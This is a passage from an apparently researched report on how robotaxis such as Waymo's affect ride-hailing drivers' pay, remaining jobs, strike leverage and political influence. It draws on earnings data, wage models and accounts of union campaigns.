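- If AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labor scarce again.

The 20-year and five-year periods come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, so the simulations show what would follow from his dates and aren't independent forecasts.

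Wages collapse only under some assumptions. If there are always some tasks that machines can't do, the result depends on how quickly the human share of tasks shrinks. With the values that Korinek and Suh chose, wages can rise forever if that share shrinks by less than 18% a year, and they collapse if it shrinks faster. The exact figure means little outside the model, in which a fully automated economy also grows by 18% a year. But the comparison shows why the same technology could raise wages or make them collapse, depending on how fast it spreads.

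A society could also choose to keep some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and a city could do something similar by limiting the number of robotaxis. In their simulation, a government that slows automation enough can keep wages growing indefinitely. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all of the output it could have had. Wages can also recover if AI speeds up research, because new technology makes everyone who still works more productive.

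Land, minerals and other resources in fixed supply have the opposite effect. When Korinek and Suh add such a resource to the business-as-usual version, wages peak after about ten years. After 25 years, labor is no longer scarce enough to keep its pay above the return on capital, even though some tasks still require people.

Wages don't have to fall for everyone at once. In another extension of the model, workers differ in the hardest task they can do. Once a machine can do a worker's hardest task, that worker earns only what the machine earns, while other workers' pay may keep rising. This could happen to drivers before it happens to nurses or electricians. A driver who lost her bargaining power over Uber could then leave for a better job if she were able to learn it, and the least she would accept for a ride might rise from $8 to $12. If wages collapsed across the economy, she would have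 no better job to go to and might accept $5, provided a robotaxi couldn't do the ride for less.

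## What has happened to drivers in cities with robotaxis?

Drivers in four American cities with robotaxis earned less per hour in July 2025 than a year earlier, while hourly pay nationwide rose slightly. By the spring of 2026, Uber and Lyft were keeping a smaller share of each fare in cities with robotaxis, and San Francisco drivers were earning more per quarter than in 2024. Both findings come from Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings, and neither shows how much of the change robotaxis caused.

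### How many rides robotaxis provide

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was operating in 15 American cities at the end of October 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). The best records come from California, which requires Waymo to report its trips. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates from them that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Growth was uneven, with an average of only about 288,000 rides a week in July and August. Waymo had kept its cars off freeways from May until the end of July.

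The national total is harder to estimate. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) lists fleet sizes that Bloomberg compiled in September. Waymo had at least 3,800 cars, including more than 1,200 around San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. If its cars in other states were as busy as those in California, it would have provided about 650,000 rides a week. The true number is probably lower, because service in some of the other cities had only just begun. Waymo had reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February, and Quartz wrote early in the year that the company expected to pass a million by the end of 2026.

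That is still a small part of the American market. Brinley, the analyst who doubts that robotaxis are cheaper than drivers yet, told Observer that there are too few robotaxis nationally to change what people pay to get around. S&P Global expects robotaxis to make about 10% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 and as many trips as human drivers around 2041. But more than half of Waymo's cars were in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas, so drivers there face much more competition from robotaxis than the average American driver does.

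Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest operator in China, where its rivals include WeRide and Pony.ai, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Baidu (2026) reported that Apollo Go had reached 30 cities worldwide by October and that its cars drove about 34 million kilometers autonomously from July to September. Waymo drove about 54 million kilometers in California alone during those months, but nearly half of that was without a passenger, so distance is a poor guide to rides. In Shenzhen, Apollo Go's fully driverless rides rose by about 170% in a single quarter. Baidu did not publish a total number of rides, and its results don't cover what happened to taxi drivers in the cities where Apollo Go operates.

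Waymo's fares don't yet show what a robotaxi ride will cost in the long run. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $5.50 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, though some of that loss comes from the division's other businesses. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October, so it could keep losing money for some time while it competes with drivers.

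### Gridwise's two findings

Gridwise's *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?* (2025) reports that the median driver's hourly pay fell by 3.8% to 6.9% in four cities with robotaxis between July 2024 and July 2025. Median hourly pay rose by 1.0% nationwide over the same period.

Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* covers a longer period, from the second quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, and adds Atlanta. It focuses on the platform fee rate, the share of the passenger's price that the company keeps as its fee. That rate fell by 17.6% across the five cities and rose by 6.9% in the rest of the country.

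| City | Hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 | Monthly earnings, same period | Trips per hour, same period | Platform fee rate, Q2 2024 to Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | +7.8% | −5.1% | −46.3% |
| Austin | −5.3% | −7.0% | +1.3% | −18.4% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −18.4% | −9.9% | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −9.0% | +0.9% | −12.9% |
| Atlanta | no figure | no figure | no figure | −28.7% |
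| Nationwide (for fees, the rest of the country) | +1.0% | +8.0% | −2.7% | +6.9% |

San Francisco changed the most. The median passenger there paid $16.95 in both years, but the platform's fee dropped from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip. Drivers earned 16% more per quarter. Across the five cities, average bonus pay rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip, a 186% increase, compared with 41% nationwide. Incentive pay, which Gridwise counts separately, fell from $0.41 to $0.18, so the two combined rose by about 70 cents a trip.

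Between these reports, Gridwise (2026) published figures that run to the end of 2025. Trips per hour in the five cities had fallen by 5.3% over a year, about twice the national decline. Avedian reports in *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Cut Into Rideshare Trips* that hourly pay fell by 3.7% in Los Angeles, 1.7% in San Francisco and 0.4% in Phoenix. Hourly pay in San Francisco was still falling in late 2025, but more slowly than before.

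Gridwise sells analytics about drivers, and the investors it courts would presumably like to know early whether robotaxis are hurting Uber. It therefore has a reason to publish striking results, though not obviously to favor bad news over good. It says its comparison "can't separate the effect of AV service from other market factors". *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Uber has also disputed Gridwise's broader data on fares and pay, saying that they cover "a very small fraction" of workers. Gridwise says its data include more than 800 million trips, but even a sample that large can be misleading if the drivers who track their earnings differ from those who don't.

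The first finding also isn't a clean before-and-after comparison. Waymo had run a full commercial service in Phoenix since 2020 and expanded in San Francisco in June 2024, just before the period began. Only Los Angeles and Austin got their services during the year. In Los Angeles, protests reduced Waymo's ridership in the summer of 2025 and may have reduced human drivers' trips too.

Pay also varies widely between cities for reasons unrelated to robotaxis. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* gives figures from another earnings app, Solo, for ride-hailing and delivery workers in 2025. Average hourly earnings fell by nearly 8% in Denver, where Waymo didn't start its service until September 2026, and rose by about 1% in Atlanta, where Waymo cars were already carrying Uber's passengers. A fall of 5% in one robotaxi city could easily be ordinary variation. The fall in hourly pay across all four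 of Gridwise's cities is more suggestive of an effect from robotaxis.

### How pay can fall and rise at the same time

The simplest explanation is that drivers worked longer hours, and Gridwise suggests this may be the reason for the increase. Suppose a San Francisco driver made $30 an hour for 100 hours a month in July 2024. A 6.9% fall would cut that to about $27.90 an hour. To earn 7.8% more per month, as the median San Francisco driver did, she would have to work about 116 hours. This is only a rough guide, because medians for different measures needn't fit together exactly.

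The same arithmetic gives the opposite result in Los Angeles, where a typical driver would have worked about 14% fewer hours. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports more recent Gridwise data showing that drivers there have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. Some may have found better work, and others may have gone home because the app had no rides for them.

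The 16% increase in San Francisco may be no better than the national average. Gridwise does not compare it with a national figure, but its earlier report found that monthly earnings across the country rose by 8% in the first of the two years. If they rose by another 8% in the second, the national increase would be almost 17%.

Drivers who quit can change the figures too. If five drivers earn $1,000, $2,000, $5,000, $8,000 and $9,000 a quarter, the median is $5,000. If the two who earn least quit, the median rises to $8,000, although no driver earns more. The remaining drivers may then earn more, because fewer drivers compete for each trip.

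Hourly pay could be a misleading measure of how robotaxis affect drivers in the long run. Hall and colleagues found that hourly earnings rose after fare increases but soon fell back, and the same process should work in reverse. If robotaxis took a fifth of the trips, drivers would wait longer and earn less until enough of them left, and hourly pay might then recover. If it did, a chart of hourly pay would show only a temporary dip, even though the platform needed fewer drivers.

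Pay per trip can also mislead because it can rise while a driver's total pay falls. For example, a driver who makes two short trips at $8 each and two long ones at $20 each averages $14 per trip. If passengers start taking robotaxis for the short trips, her average rises to $20 while her total falls from $56 to $40. Quartz reported that pay per trip rose in most robotaxi cities in late 2025, but that nobody could tell whether the cause was higher fares, more generous pay from platforms or a different mix of rides.

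The falling platform fees are harder to explain by longer hours or driver departures, since a company doesn't have to lower its cut when drivers work longer. The companies may have been paying drivers more to keep them on the road, much as the platform in Castro, Gao and Martin's simulation favors drivers to slow their departure. Pay can also rise before it falls if automation makes the remaining human work more valuable, as in Korinek and Suh's model.

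Something local probably contributed to the change in San Francisco, since California's new bargaining law also covers Los Angeles, where the platform fee rate fell by only 3.3%. The law could explain part of the change, because the lower insurance requirements that came with it would have left more of each fare for drivers, and Uber and Lyft may have wanted drivers to feel less need for a union. Robotaxis are a good candidate for the local cause, but so is the money the AI boom has brought to the city.

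The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* reports that experienced drivers in Austin said their earnings had fallen by 30 to 40% since Waymo arrived, while Gridwise put the fall in the median driver's monthly earnings at 7%. People who have lost a lot of income are more likely to agree to an interview about it. Still, a full-time driver who relied on downtown trips could well have lost several times as much as the median driver.

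### What passengers pay and how long they wait

Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco area cost more than Uber and took longer to arrive in a recent comparison. If they had been cheaper and just as quick, drivers would probably have been losing passengers fast. Between late November 2025 and January 1, 2026, Obi, an app that compares ride prices, found a median price of $17.25 for Waymo, $14.94 for Uber and $12.99 for Lyft (Obi, 2026). The average wait was 5.7 minutes for Waymo, 3.2 for Uber and 5.1 for Lyft.

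Many passengers were paying more for a robotaxi than for a human driver, and often waiting longer. Obi's chief executive, Ashwini Anburajan, says they treated it as a premium product. Some presumably like having no driver in the car. Uber can't win those passengers back by matching Waymo's fares, because its own are already lower.

The gap between Waymo's prices and those of Uber and Lyft narrowed during 2025 and widened again in early 2026. Waymo cost 30 to 40% more than Uber or Lyft in Obi's first study, in the spring of 2025, and 12 to 27% more by the end of that year. Waymo's average price had fallen slightly, but most of the change came from price increases of 12% at Uber and 7% at Lyft. In April 2026, Obi (2026) reported that Waymo's average price had risen by 18% since December, compared with 12% for Lyft and 5% for Uber. Applied to Obi's earlier averages, those increases would put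 Waymo about 27% above Uber and 34% above Lyft, close to the gap in spring 2025.

Obi's figures are hard to reconcile with Gridwise's finding that San Francisco's median price was the same in 2026 as in 2024. Obi records the prices shown to people comparing apps, while Gridwise uses completed trips. The two also start from different dates, and Obi's winter study included the holidays. If Gridwise is right, Uber and Lyft held fares steady and took less for themselves, but higher fares could have helped cover the drivers' raise if Obi's figures are closer to what passengers paid.

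Tesla's service was far cheaper, with a median price of $7.39, but it still had a human safety driver in each car and an average wait of about 15 minutes. Its average price had risen by 41% by April. These prices are weak evidence of what a driverless ride costs to provide, since Tesla was paying for a person in the car as well as the technology. They do show how little a company may be willing to charge while it tries to build a business. A fully driverless service that charged $8 and arrived in four minutes would put much more pressure on drivers than Waymo does.

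S&P Global projections cited by Gridwise suggest that robotaxis would need to charge around $1 a mile to be profitable on a large scale, compared with about $3.25 for human drivers. In San Francisco, a $17 Waymo fare works out at roughly $4 a mile, based on the company's average California ride of 4.25 miles in the third quarter.

### Who still needs the drivers?

Hourly pay and trips per hour both fell, as we would expect if drivers were losing leverage because robotaxis took some of their work. This supports the graded reading of the disempowerment argument, in which people lose influence while they are still needed. But trips per hour also fell nationwide, and too many drivers competing for the same passengers would have a similar effect.

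The falling fees suggest that Uber and Lyft still need drivers badly enough to give up some income. Waymo may have increased that need, because a passenger in San Francisco who can't get an Uber can open Waymo's app and may keep using it. A shortage of drivers could therefore cost Uber more than it did when the main alternative was Lyft, which often uses the same drivers.

If every human driver in San Francisco logged off, more than 1,200 robotaxis would still be on the road in the area, whereas a few years ago there would have been very few. Drivers could therefore become more important to Uber even as the city comes to depend on them less. Gridwise doesn't draw this conclusion, and its figures can't prove it. But the distinction matters because Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about how much a whole society relies on people, and a raise from a company under pressure from robotaxis would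 be poor evidence that society still depends on its drivers.

Austin and Atlanta offer a partial test of whether competition with Waymo raises drivers' share of the fare, because Uber has had exclusive access to Waymo's cars there. Uber keeps the customer when a passenger in those cities rides in a Waymo, so it should have less reason to pay drivers generously than in Los Angeles, where Waymo competes through its own app. Yet platform fee rates fell by 18% in Austin and 29% in Atlanta, far more than in Los Angeles. Either competition with Waymo isn't the main cause of the lower fees, or other differences between the cities are hiding its effect. Waymo plans to offer rides through its own app in Austin and Atlanta from January 2028. If competition has been pushing up drivers' share, that share should rise further in both cities.

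The bonuses in these cities may be temporary, as Uber's were in 2021. Bonuses also rose outside the robotaxi cities. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* found that bonus pay nationwide grew 18.2% in a year and that average pay reached a record $15.78 a trip.

Uber's recent complaints about a driver shortage don't help explain the American figures, because they concern other countries. According to Zacks' *UBER Q3 Earnings Call Highlights AV Expansion and Mobility Challenges*, the company faced high fuel costs in Brazil and India and immigration-related shortages in Canada.

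### What a better study would compare

Economists don't yet seem to have published a study of drivers' pay before and after robotaxis entered American cities, though work on Chinese cities may exist in Chinese. A good study would follow the same drivers for months before and after robotaxis arrived and compare them with drivers in similar cities that had none. In its simplest form, it would estimate

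log(hourly pay) = driver + week + β × robotaxi share

where the robotaxi share is the proportion of a city's rides that robotaxis provide that week. The driver term accounts for lasting differences between people, such as the car they own or the hours they prefer. The week term accounts for things that affect every city at once, such as a holiday or a rise in fuel prices. β then measures how pay changes as robotaxis take more of the market. If β were −0.5, an increase in their share from 10% to 20% would go with a fall of about 5% in hourly pay.

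*Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) used parts of this method to study a related question: what happened when Lyft gave drivers an earnings guarantee and clearer information about their pay. It accounted for lasting differences between drivers and measured hours online, hourly earnings, the share of time spent on trips and passengers' waiting times. The effect on many of these outcomes was largest in the first week and then shrank, so a study of robotaxis would also need to run well past their launch.

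*Transportation Technology and Gentrification* (2024) tracked taxi and limousine businesses in American metropolitan areas as ride-hailing apps arrived. These businesses' share of all one-person businesses more than tripled within five years, to 3.1%, with no clear trend beforehand. Most of the new businesses were presumably ride-hailing drivers. The same records could show whether drivers quit when robotaxis arrive, since robotaxis aren't registered as one-person businesses.

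A study of pay alone would miss drivers who quit, so researchers would also have to count how many people drive and for how long. If pay and the number of drivers both fell, that would suggest that robotaxis had taken passengers from drivers. If pay rose while the number of drivers fell, the platform might be struggling to keep drivers.

Waymo also chooses where to launch. If it prefers cities where demand for rides is growing, drivers' pay might rise after the launch even if robotaxis are holding pay down. Comparing neighborhoods inside and outside a service area would avoid some of this problem but create another, because drivers who lose trips inside the area can move outside it and lower pay there.

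Waymo's freeway pause in 2026 could help show whether robotaxis take work from drivers, because it made robotaxis less useful for longer trips and Waymo presumably didn't time it to suit the market for drivers. If robotaxis do take work, drivers in San Francisco and Los Angeles should have picked up extra freeway trips in June and July and lost them again as Waymo returned. Shenzhen could provide a test of the opposite change, since driverless rides there nearly tripled in one quarter. Researchers would need trip records from the ride-hailing apps to see whether human drivers in Shenzhen lost work at the same time or passengers took more rides.

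## Do platform workers help build their replacements, and what work is left for people?

Some platform workers record data that could help machines replace drivers, but the leading robotaxi company doesn't depend on them for it. Much of what couriers record seems more useful for automating other people's jobs. Robotaxis still need people to clean, charge, repair and advise them. These workers could probably disrupt a service by striking, but they are few, they work for several employers, and some are on another continent.

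### What platforms have said about replacing drivers

Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, told a technology conference in 2014 that Uber could be expensive because "you're paying for the other dude in the car". Time reported that he would happily replace his drivers with a self-driving fleet. Drivers were protesting about pay at the time, and Uber had responded by claiming they could make up to $90,000 a year.

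Uber's current management expects the same result, but more slowly. According to Fortune (2026), Khosrowshahi believes that robots could drive most of Uber's rides within a couple of decades. Uber now relies on partners that make self-driving technology, and Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026) reports that it could commit up to $10 billion to autonomous vehicles. That is less than half of what Uber paid drivers and couriers in one quarter of 2025.

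S&P Global (2026) reported in April that Uber aimed to offer robotaxis in at least 15 cities by the end of the year, about half of them in the United States, and to have 100,000 autonomous vehicles by 2027. But Uber forecasts only a little over 2,000 fully driverless vehicles for 2027, so the 100,000 figure looks more like a long-term ambition than a schedule.

Uber has also become more careful about how it describes the shift to robotaxis. Harry Hartfield, its director of autonomous vehicle policy, told Axios that robotaxis won't succeed in Chicago, Boston or New York unless Uber deals with the "tough issues" there. In a May policy paper, Uber accepts that it will need partnerships with workers as well as officials.

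DoorDash is automating deliveries on a smaller scale. The newsletter Wyde reports that the company partners with Waymo in Phoenix and, in Los Angeles, with Serve Robotics, which makes sidewalk delivery robots.

### How work becomes training data

A driver with cameras on her car can record how people behave on the road during a paid trip. Developers of self-driving cars can use such recordings to train and test their software. CBS News' *Uber looks to cash in on self-driving cars* describes a program Uber has started to collect this kind of data for its robotaxi partners. Uber is beginning with its 50,000 fleet partners, the people and companies that own several vehicles and manage the drivers who use them.

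Uber is therefore dealing first with the cars' owners. A driver for one of these fleets may produce the data by driving, but whether she earns anything extra presumably depends on the owner.

Uber also planned to put 500 Hyundai electric cars on the road in 2026 with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The data would go to partners including Waymo, Avride and WeRide, according to S&P Global's *Uber to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric SUV with sensors*. Uber uses video from outward-facing cameras for research on self-driving models and has a separate privacy notice for this video. Anyone who may have walked past one of these cars can ask Uber to delete the footage, but Uber promises only its best effort to determine whether they appear in it.

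For Waymo, this data is at most a supplement. Its own fleet of about 3,000 cars was already driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026, and the company employs professional drivers to validate its technology. If every Uber driver refused to carry a camera, Waymo could continue much as before, but a smaller developer with few cars of its own would lose more.

Other programs pay workers for small tasks that have little to do with driving. *Uber is paying drivers extra to train its AI models* (Lozo, 2025) describes the "digital tasks" Uber announced for drivers in October 2025, such as uploading a Spanish-language menu while parked. DoorDash followed in March 2026 with an app called Tasks, which couriers can use to record an unscripted conversation in Spanish or film themselves folding clothes and loading a dishwasher. In one task, the courier washes five dishes and holds each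 one up to the camera.

A DoorDash spokesperson said the company would use the recordings to evaluate its own AI models and those of partners in retail, insurance, hospitality and technology (Claims Journal, *DoorDash’s New Paid Tasks Turn Couriers into AI and Robot Trainers*, 2026). DoorDash also advertises the service to businesses as a way to collect AI training data, and says its more than 8 million couriers can reach almost anywhere in the country. That figure is the number of people who could take a task, and it doesn't show how many have. We also can't tell from it, or from Uber's 50,000 fleet partners, how much workers are recording or how much the companies are paying for it.

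A courier who films herself washing dishes is more likely to help replace kitchen workers than couriers. Some other tasks are closer to her own job. Ethan Beatty, who runs DoorDash Tasks, says nobody can deliver to a door they can't find or buy milk without knowing what is on the shelf. Couriers learn these things on the job, and a delivery robot would need to know them too.

Refusing to make recordings may protect couriers less than refusing to deliver meals, though none of these sources makes this argument. A platform needs couriers for each day's deliveries, so they can withhold their labor again and again. But once a company has a video of someone folding a shirt, it can keep using the video after she quits or goes on strike. Workers also have to refuse before anyone knows how valuable the data will be.

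A courier who alone refuses to film herself washing dishes achieves little, because someone else can film the same chore. A lone #DeclineNow driver achieved just as little, but was trying to raise drivers' pay. The courier gives up money today mainly to protect kitchen workers she has never met.

### What drivers did besides driving

Kalanick, in his remark, treats the driver as a cost that disappears when the car drives itself. In *Shifting, Not Shrinking?*, George Washington University researchers Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023) looked at what else drivers do. They took 11 robotaxi rides in the summer of 2022, interviewed 13 experts who together covered the operations of six self-driving companies, and drew on two earlier studies of taxi and ride-hailing drivers, one of them by Cameron. They identified nine functions that a taxi service needs, and who or what performs each one.

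| Function | Ride-hailing with drivers | Robotaxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | Car |
| Cleaning and refueling | Driver | Service technician |
| Helping passengers inside the car | Driver | Nobody |
| Answering passengers' questions | Driver and app | Remote assistant and app |
| Dealing with crashes and breakdowns | Driver | Field support agent |
| Monitoring and advising the car remotely | Nobody | Remote assistant |
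| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic |
| Matching cars with passengers | App | App |
| Collecting fares | App | App |

The ride-hailing driver has a part in five of the nine functions. In a robotaxi service, the car takes over one of these, paid staff take over most of three others, and nobody takes over the last. The service also creates a new job for the remote assistant. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a robotaxi company is more like an old-fashioned taxi company than like Uber, because it needs expensive cars and people to look after them. They don't estimate how many jobs this will create or destroy.

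Cleaning is the least appealing of these jobs. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a Waymo depot worker who said human feces was not the nastiest thing they had found in a back seat. A human driver would also have had to clean up such messes, unpaid, but could have told the passenger to get out.

Closing a car door can be a paid job. A Waymo can't move if a passenger leaves a door ajar, so in Atlanta DoorDash notifies nearby couriers, who can earn around $11 by driving over and shutting it, according to The Next Web (2026). Waymo needs someone to come, but any nearby courier can do the job.

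Helping passengers is harder to automate. One expert told Kaplan and colleagues that very little technology can substitute for "the people helping people part". Barriers to boarding vary so much between disabled passengers that designing a car for all of them could cost too much. Gruberg, a taxi advocate, told Local News Matters that disabled people are far better off with a human driver. Several disability organizations disagree and have praised robotaxis for being easy to use and for sparing passengers uncomfortable encounters with drivers. Kaplan and colleagues also cite a pilot program in which some women preferred having no driver because drivers had assaulted them.

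Some of the remaining work may not last. One expert described companies that could fit a car with cheap self-driving equipment so it could drive itself to the charger and through the car wash at night. Some companies still employed dispatchers to spread cars around the city, but Kaplan and colleagues expect that role to shrink as services become established. They think mechanics will still be needed, and they doubt remote assistance will ever disappear completely, because unusual situations will always come up on the road.

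Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, emphasizes the jobs that remain, telling Fortune that people still rotate the tires and work on the vehicles. Waymo is also paying for scholarships for technicians. Many field support agents used to be safety drivers, who sat in test cars to take over if something went wrong, and Tesla prefers remote assistants with ride-hailing experience. But the drivers who lost their jobs may not be the ones who get the new ones. Kaplan and colleagues point out that many taxi and ride-hailing drivers are immigrants or members of racial minorities who couldn't get full-time wage work, and they question whether those drivers could realistically move into the new roles.

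### How many people does a robotaxi need?

Remote assistance is the only one of these jobs with good staffing figures. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving companies about it by letter. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its assistants can advise a truck about, say, an unusual road closure but can't drive it. The truck's software decides whether to follow the advice, and if nobody answers, the truck makes a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla is an exception, since its assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

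In its reply to Markey, Waymo says that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time. Its fleet has 3,000 cars, so there is one assistant for about every 43 cars, though some cars will be parked or charging. The fleet was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. Waymo says that when a car requests help, it usually resolves the problem before an assistant answers.

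Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock would take about 300 people working 40 hours a week. A driver working the same hours at two trips an hour would complete 80 a week, so those 400,000 rides would take 5,000 full-time drivers. On these rough assumptions, Waymo needs about one remote assistant for every 17 drivers it could replace.

That comparison leaves out the depots, where most of the remaining work is. Waymo says its operations bring "hundreds of job opportunities" to the cities it serves, for mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards and others. Some of these jobs, such as building the depots, are temporary. Waymo doesn't say how many depot workers there are per car, so nobody outside the company can tell how much labor a robotaxi ride saves.

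The need for remote assistants should also fall over time. Waymo says improvements to its software have already reduced the number of requests per mile, and it expects staffing to change accordingly. But it won't publish the number of requests, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. Markey, a critic of the industry, treats the refusal as a safety problem. It also makes it harder to estimate how much damage a strike could do.

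### Could these workers stop the service?

The earlier calculation of strike power assumed that robotaxis would keep running during a drivers' strike. They may not if the people who support them walk out too. A few hundred remote assistants could have a lot of leverage, as air traffic controllers do, and they should be easier to organize than 5,000 drivers scattered across several cities.

Waymo's remote assistants would still find it hard to stop the service. They work from four centers, one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in the Philippines, with about half of the assistants in each country. If one center goes down, Waymo's system automatically sends its work to another. Waymo built this backup for outages, but it should work just as well against a strike at one center. A strike across all four would have to unite workers in two countries who may not share an employer, since outside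 contractors help supervise the Philippine staff.

The American assistants' one advantage is that only they belong to the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. Kaplan and colleagues found that some cities require a robotaxi company to have someone available at all times to answer calls from firefighters and police. If the whole team stopped work, Waymo might have to take cars off the road even if the cars could still drive. Managers could perhaps cover for a day or two, but replacements would need training and certification first.

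Other companies look more exposed. Tesla's assistants are all its own employees, based in Austin with a backup center in Palo Alto. May Mobility, a smaller company, has all its assistants at its headquarters in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has several centers in the United States, but it told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will reduce how many robotaxis are available if necessary, which is the clearest evidence that a shortage of assistants can limit a service.

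During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went out and Waymo cars got stuck. Fortune (2025) reported that one passenger tried to reach customer support for about three minutes, gave up because so many others were calling, and walked the rest of the way. The episode gives some idea of what overloaded support looks like, but the failed traffic lights started the trouble, so it isn't evidence of how the cars would cope on an ordinary day with nobody to advise them.

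Depot workers may have more power than remote assistants, because a company can't move the cleaning and charging of a San Francisco car to Manila. A depot strike would take effect more slowly than a drivers' strike, since charged cars could keep running for some hours before the fleet began to shrink. The company's best defense would be to hire other people, which is probably easy for cleaning and harder for sensor repairs. Partner companies also help Waymo run its depots, so workers who wanted a raise from Waymo might first have to bargain with a contractor that Waymo could replace.

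No strike by a robotaxi company's depot workers or remote assistants seems to have made the news, though a short stoppage at a contractor could easily have gone unreported. Unions have instead pressed Waymo from outside the company. In March 2026, the Teamsters held a press conference outside San Francisco City Hall with a service workers' union and the firefighters' union to call for good jobs and safe streets (Teamsters, 2026). At a hearing afterwards, city supervisors made Waymo testify about what had gone wrong during the blackout.

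## Does political influence last when people's labor is needed less?

Drivers and their unions have helped keep robotaxis out of Washington, D.C., Massachusetts and New York. They have won much less in San Francisco and Atlanta, where robotaxis already carry passengers. This pattern would fit the idea that people lose political influence once others can do without their labor, but it could also arise because stopping a new law is easier than passing one. The evidence about whole countries comes mostly from oil producers, whose governments can raise money without relying much on their citizens' work. Political scientists disagree about how to interpret that evidence.

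### Protests where robotaxis already operate

In January 2026, about two dozen Uber and Lyft drivers and supporters protested outside the San Francisco offices of the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that regulates ride-hailing. The commission was meeting that day to consider further rules for autonomous vehicles. A steady stream of Waymo cars drove past the protest (Associated Press, 2026).

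The protesters focused on safety. Stalled Waymos had blocked streets during the December blackout, and one had killed a popular neighborhood cat in October. When another made an illegal U-turn, the police couldn't write a ticket because it had no driver. Joseph Augusto, who drives for both Uber and Lyft, said he had nothing against the technology, but that robotaxi companies didn't seem to face the same standards as drivers. The California Gig Workers Union wanted the cars off the streets until the companies had addressed these concerns.

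The commission declined to comment on the protest, and the cars stayed on the road. California has since adopted formal policies for autonomous vehicles as they move from pilot projects to commercial service, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026).

The crowd of two dozen understates the union's strength. By June the same union had signed up roughly 80,000 drivers, a figure based on the unions' estimate of how many work in California. Signing a card that may lead to higher pay is much easier for a driver than giving up part of a Friday.

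In August 2026, Liza Ramsey of the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union asked the city council for a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). The money would pay for training and grants for drivers who lose work. The union also wants officials to ban robotaxi pickups at the airport, cap the number of robotaxis and require more data from the companies.

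The fee would add at most 5% to a $20 ride, which probably wouldn't send many passengers back to human drivers. It would compensate drivers for losing work, while the airport ban would protect some of that work. Waymo has offered to set up a $20 million fund for displaced drivers, which is as much as a $1 fee would raise from 20 million rides.

The union says its members have reported lower pay and longer waits since Waymo arrived in June 2025. Its evidence is anecdotes and screenshots from a WhatsApp group, and Ramsey accepts that fuel, insurance and other costs could explain part of the decline. Khosrowshahi says drivers in Atlanta and Austin are "making more money". He also says Uber is recruiting fewer people in both cities, partly to protect drivers' earnings. That could help, since an oversupply of drivers holds down pay. Gridwise found that hourly pay fell in Austin, but its figures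 stop at July 2025, so they can't resolve the disagreement.

Atlanta's council couldn't give the union everything it wants even if every council member agreed, because some of the proposals need action by the state, and Georgia law broadly permits autonomous vehicles.

### Where lawmakers have kept robotaxis out

Washington, D.C., lets companies test autonomous vehicles only with a human behind the wheel. Waymo had been testing there for about two years when councilmember Charles Allen proposed a bill to let robotaxis carry passengers by 2028. Unions campaigned against the bill for months because they expected ride-hailing and taxi drivers to lose their jobs. Fox 5 DC's *Local unions to rally against proposed DC 'robotaxi' bill* describes plans for a protest outside the council's headquarters in October 2026. The bill wasn't on that day's agenda, but the unions wanted to keep up the pressure.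 Reports of the campaign don't include reliable turnout figures.

Allen rewrote the bill to win over its opponents. The new version capped robotaxis at 200 per company and 800 in total. It also gave Uber and Lyft drivers the right to organize, which no other independent contractors in the District have, according to Allen in Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*. Workers who maintain robotaxis would have gained the same right. The bill died in November when a council committee split 3–3, according to Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*. The city's drivers kept robotaxis away for now, but lost a chance at the bargaining rights that drivers in California and Massachusetts already have.

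Even 800 robotaxis could have displaced many drivers. Javi Correoso, Uber's policy chief, told the council that one driverless car displaces roughly four drivers, which would mean 3,200 drivers. Uber opposed the bill, so it had a reason to choose a high number, but the figure is plausible if most drivers work part time. Each Waymo car made about 133 trips a week in February. A driver who completes two trips an hour would need about 67 hours to match that, which is less than two full-time jobs but about four 17-hour-a-week jobs.

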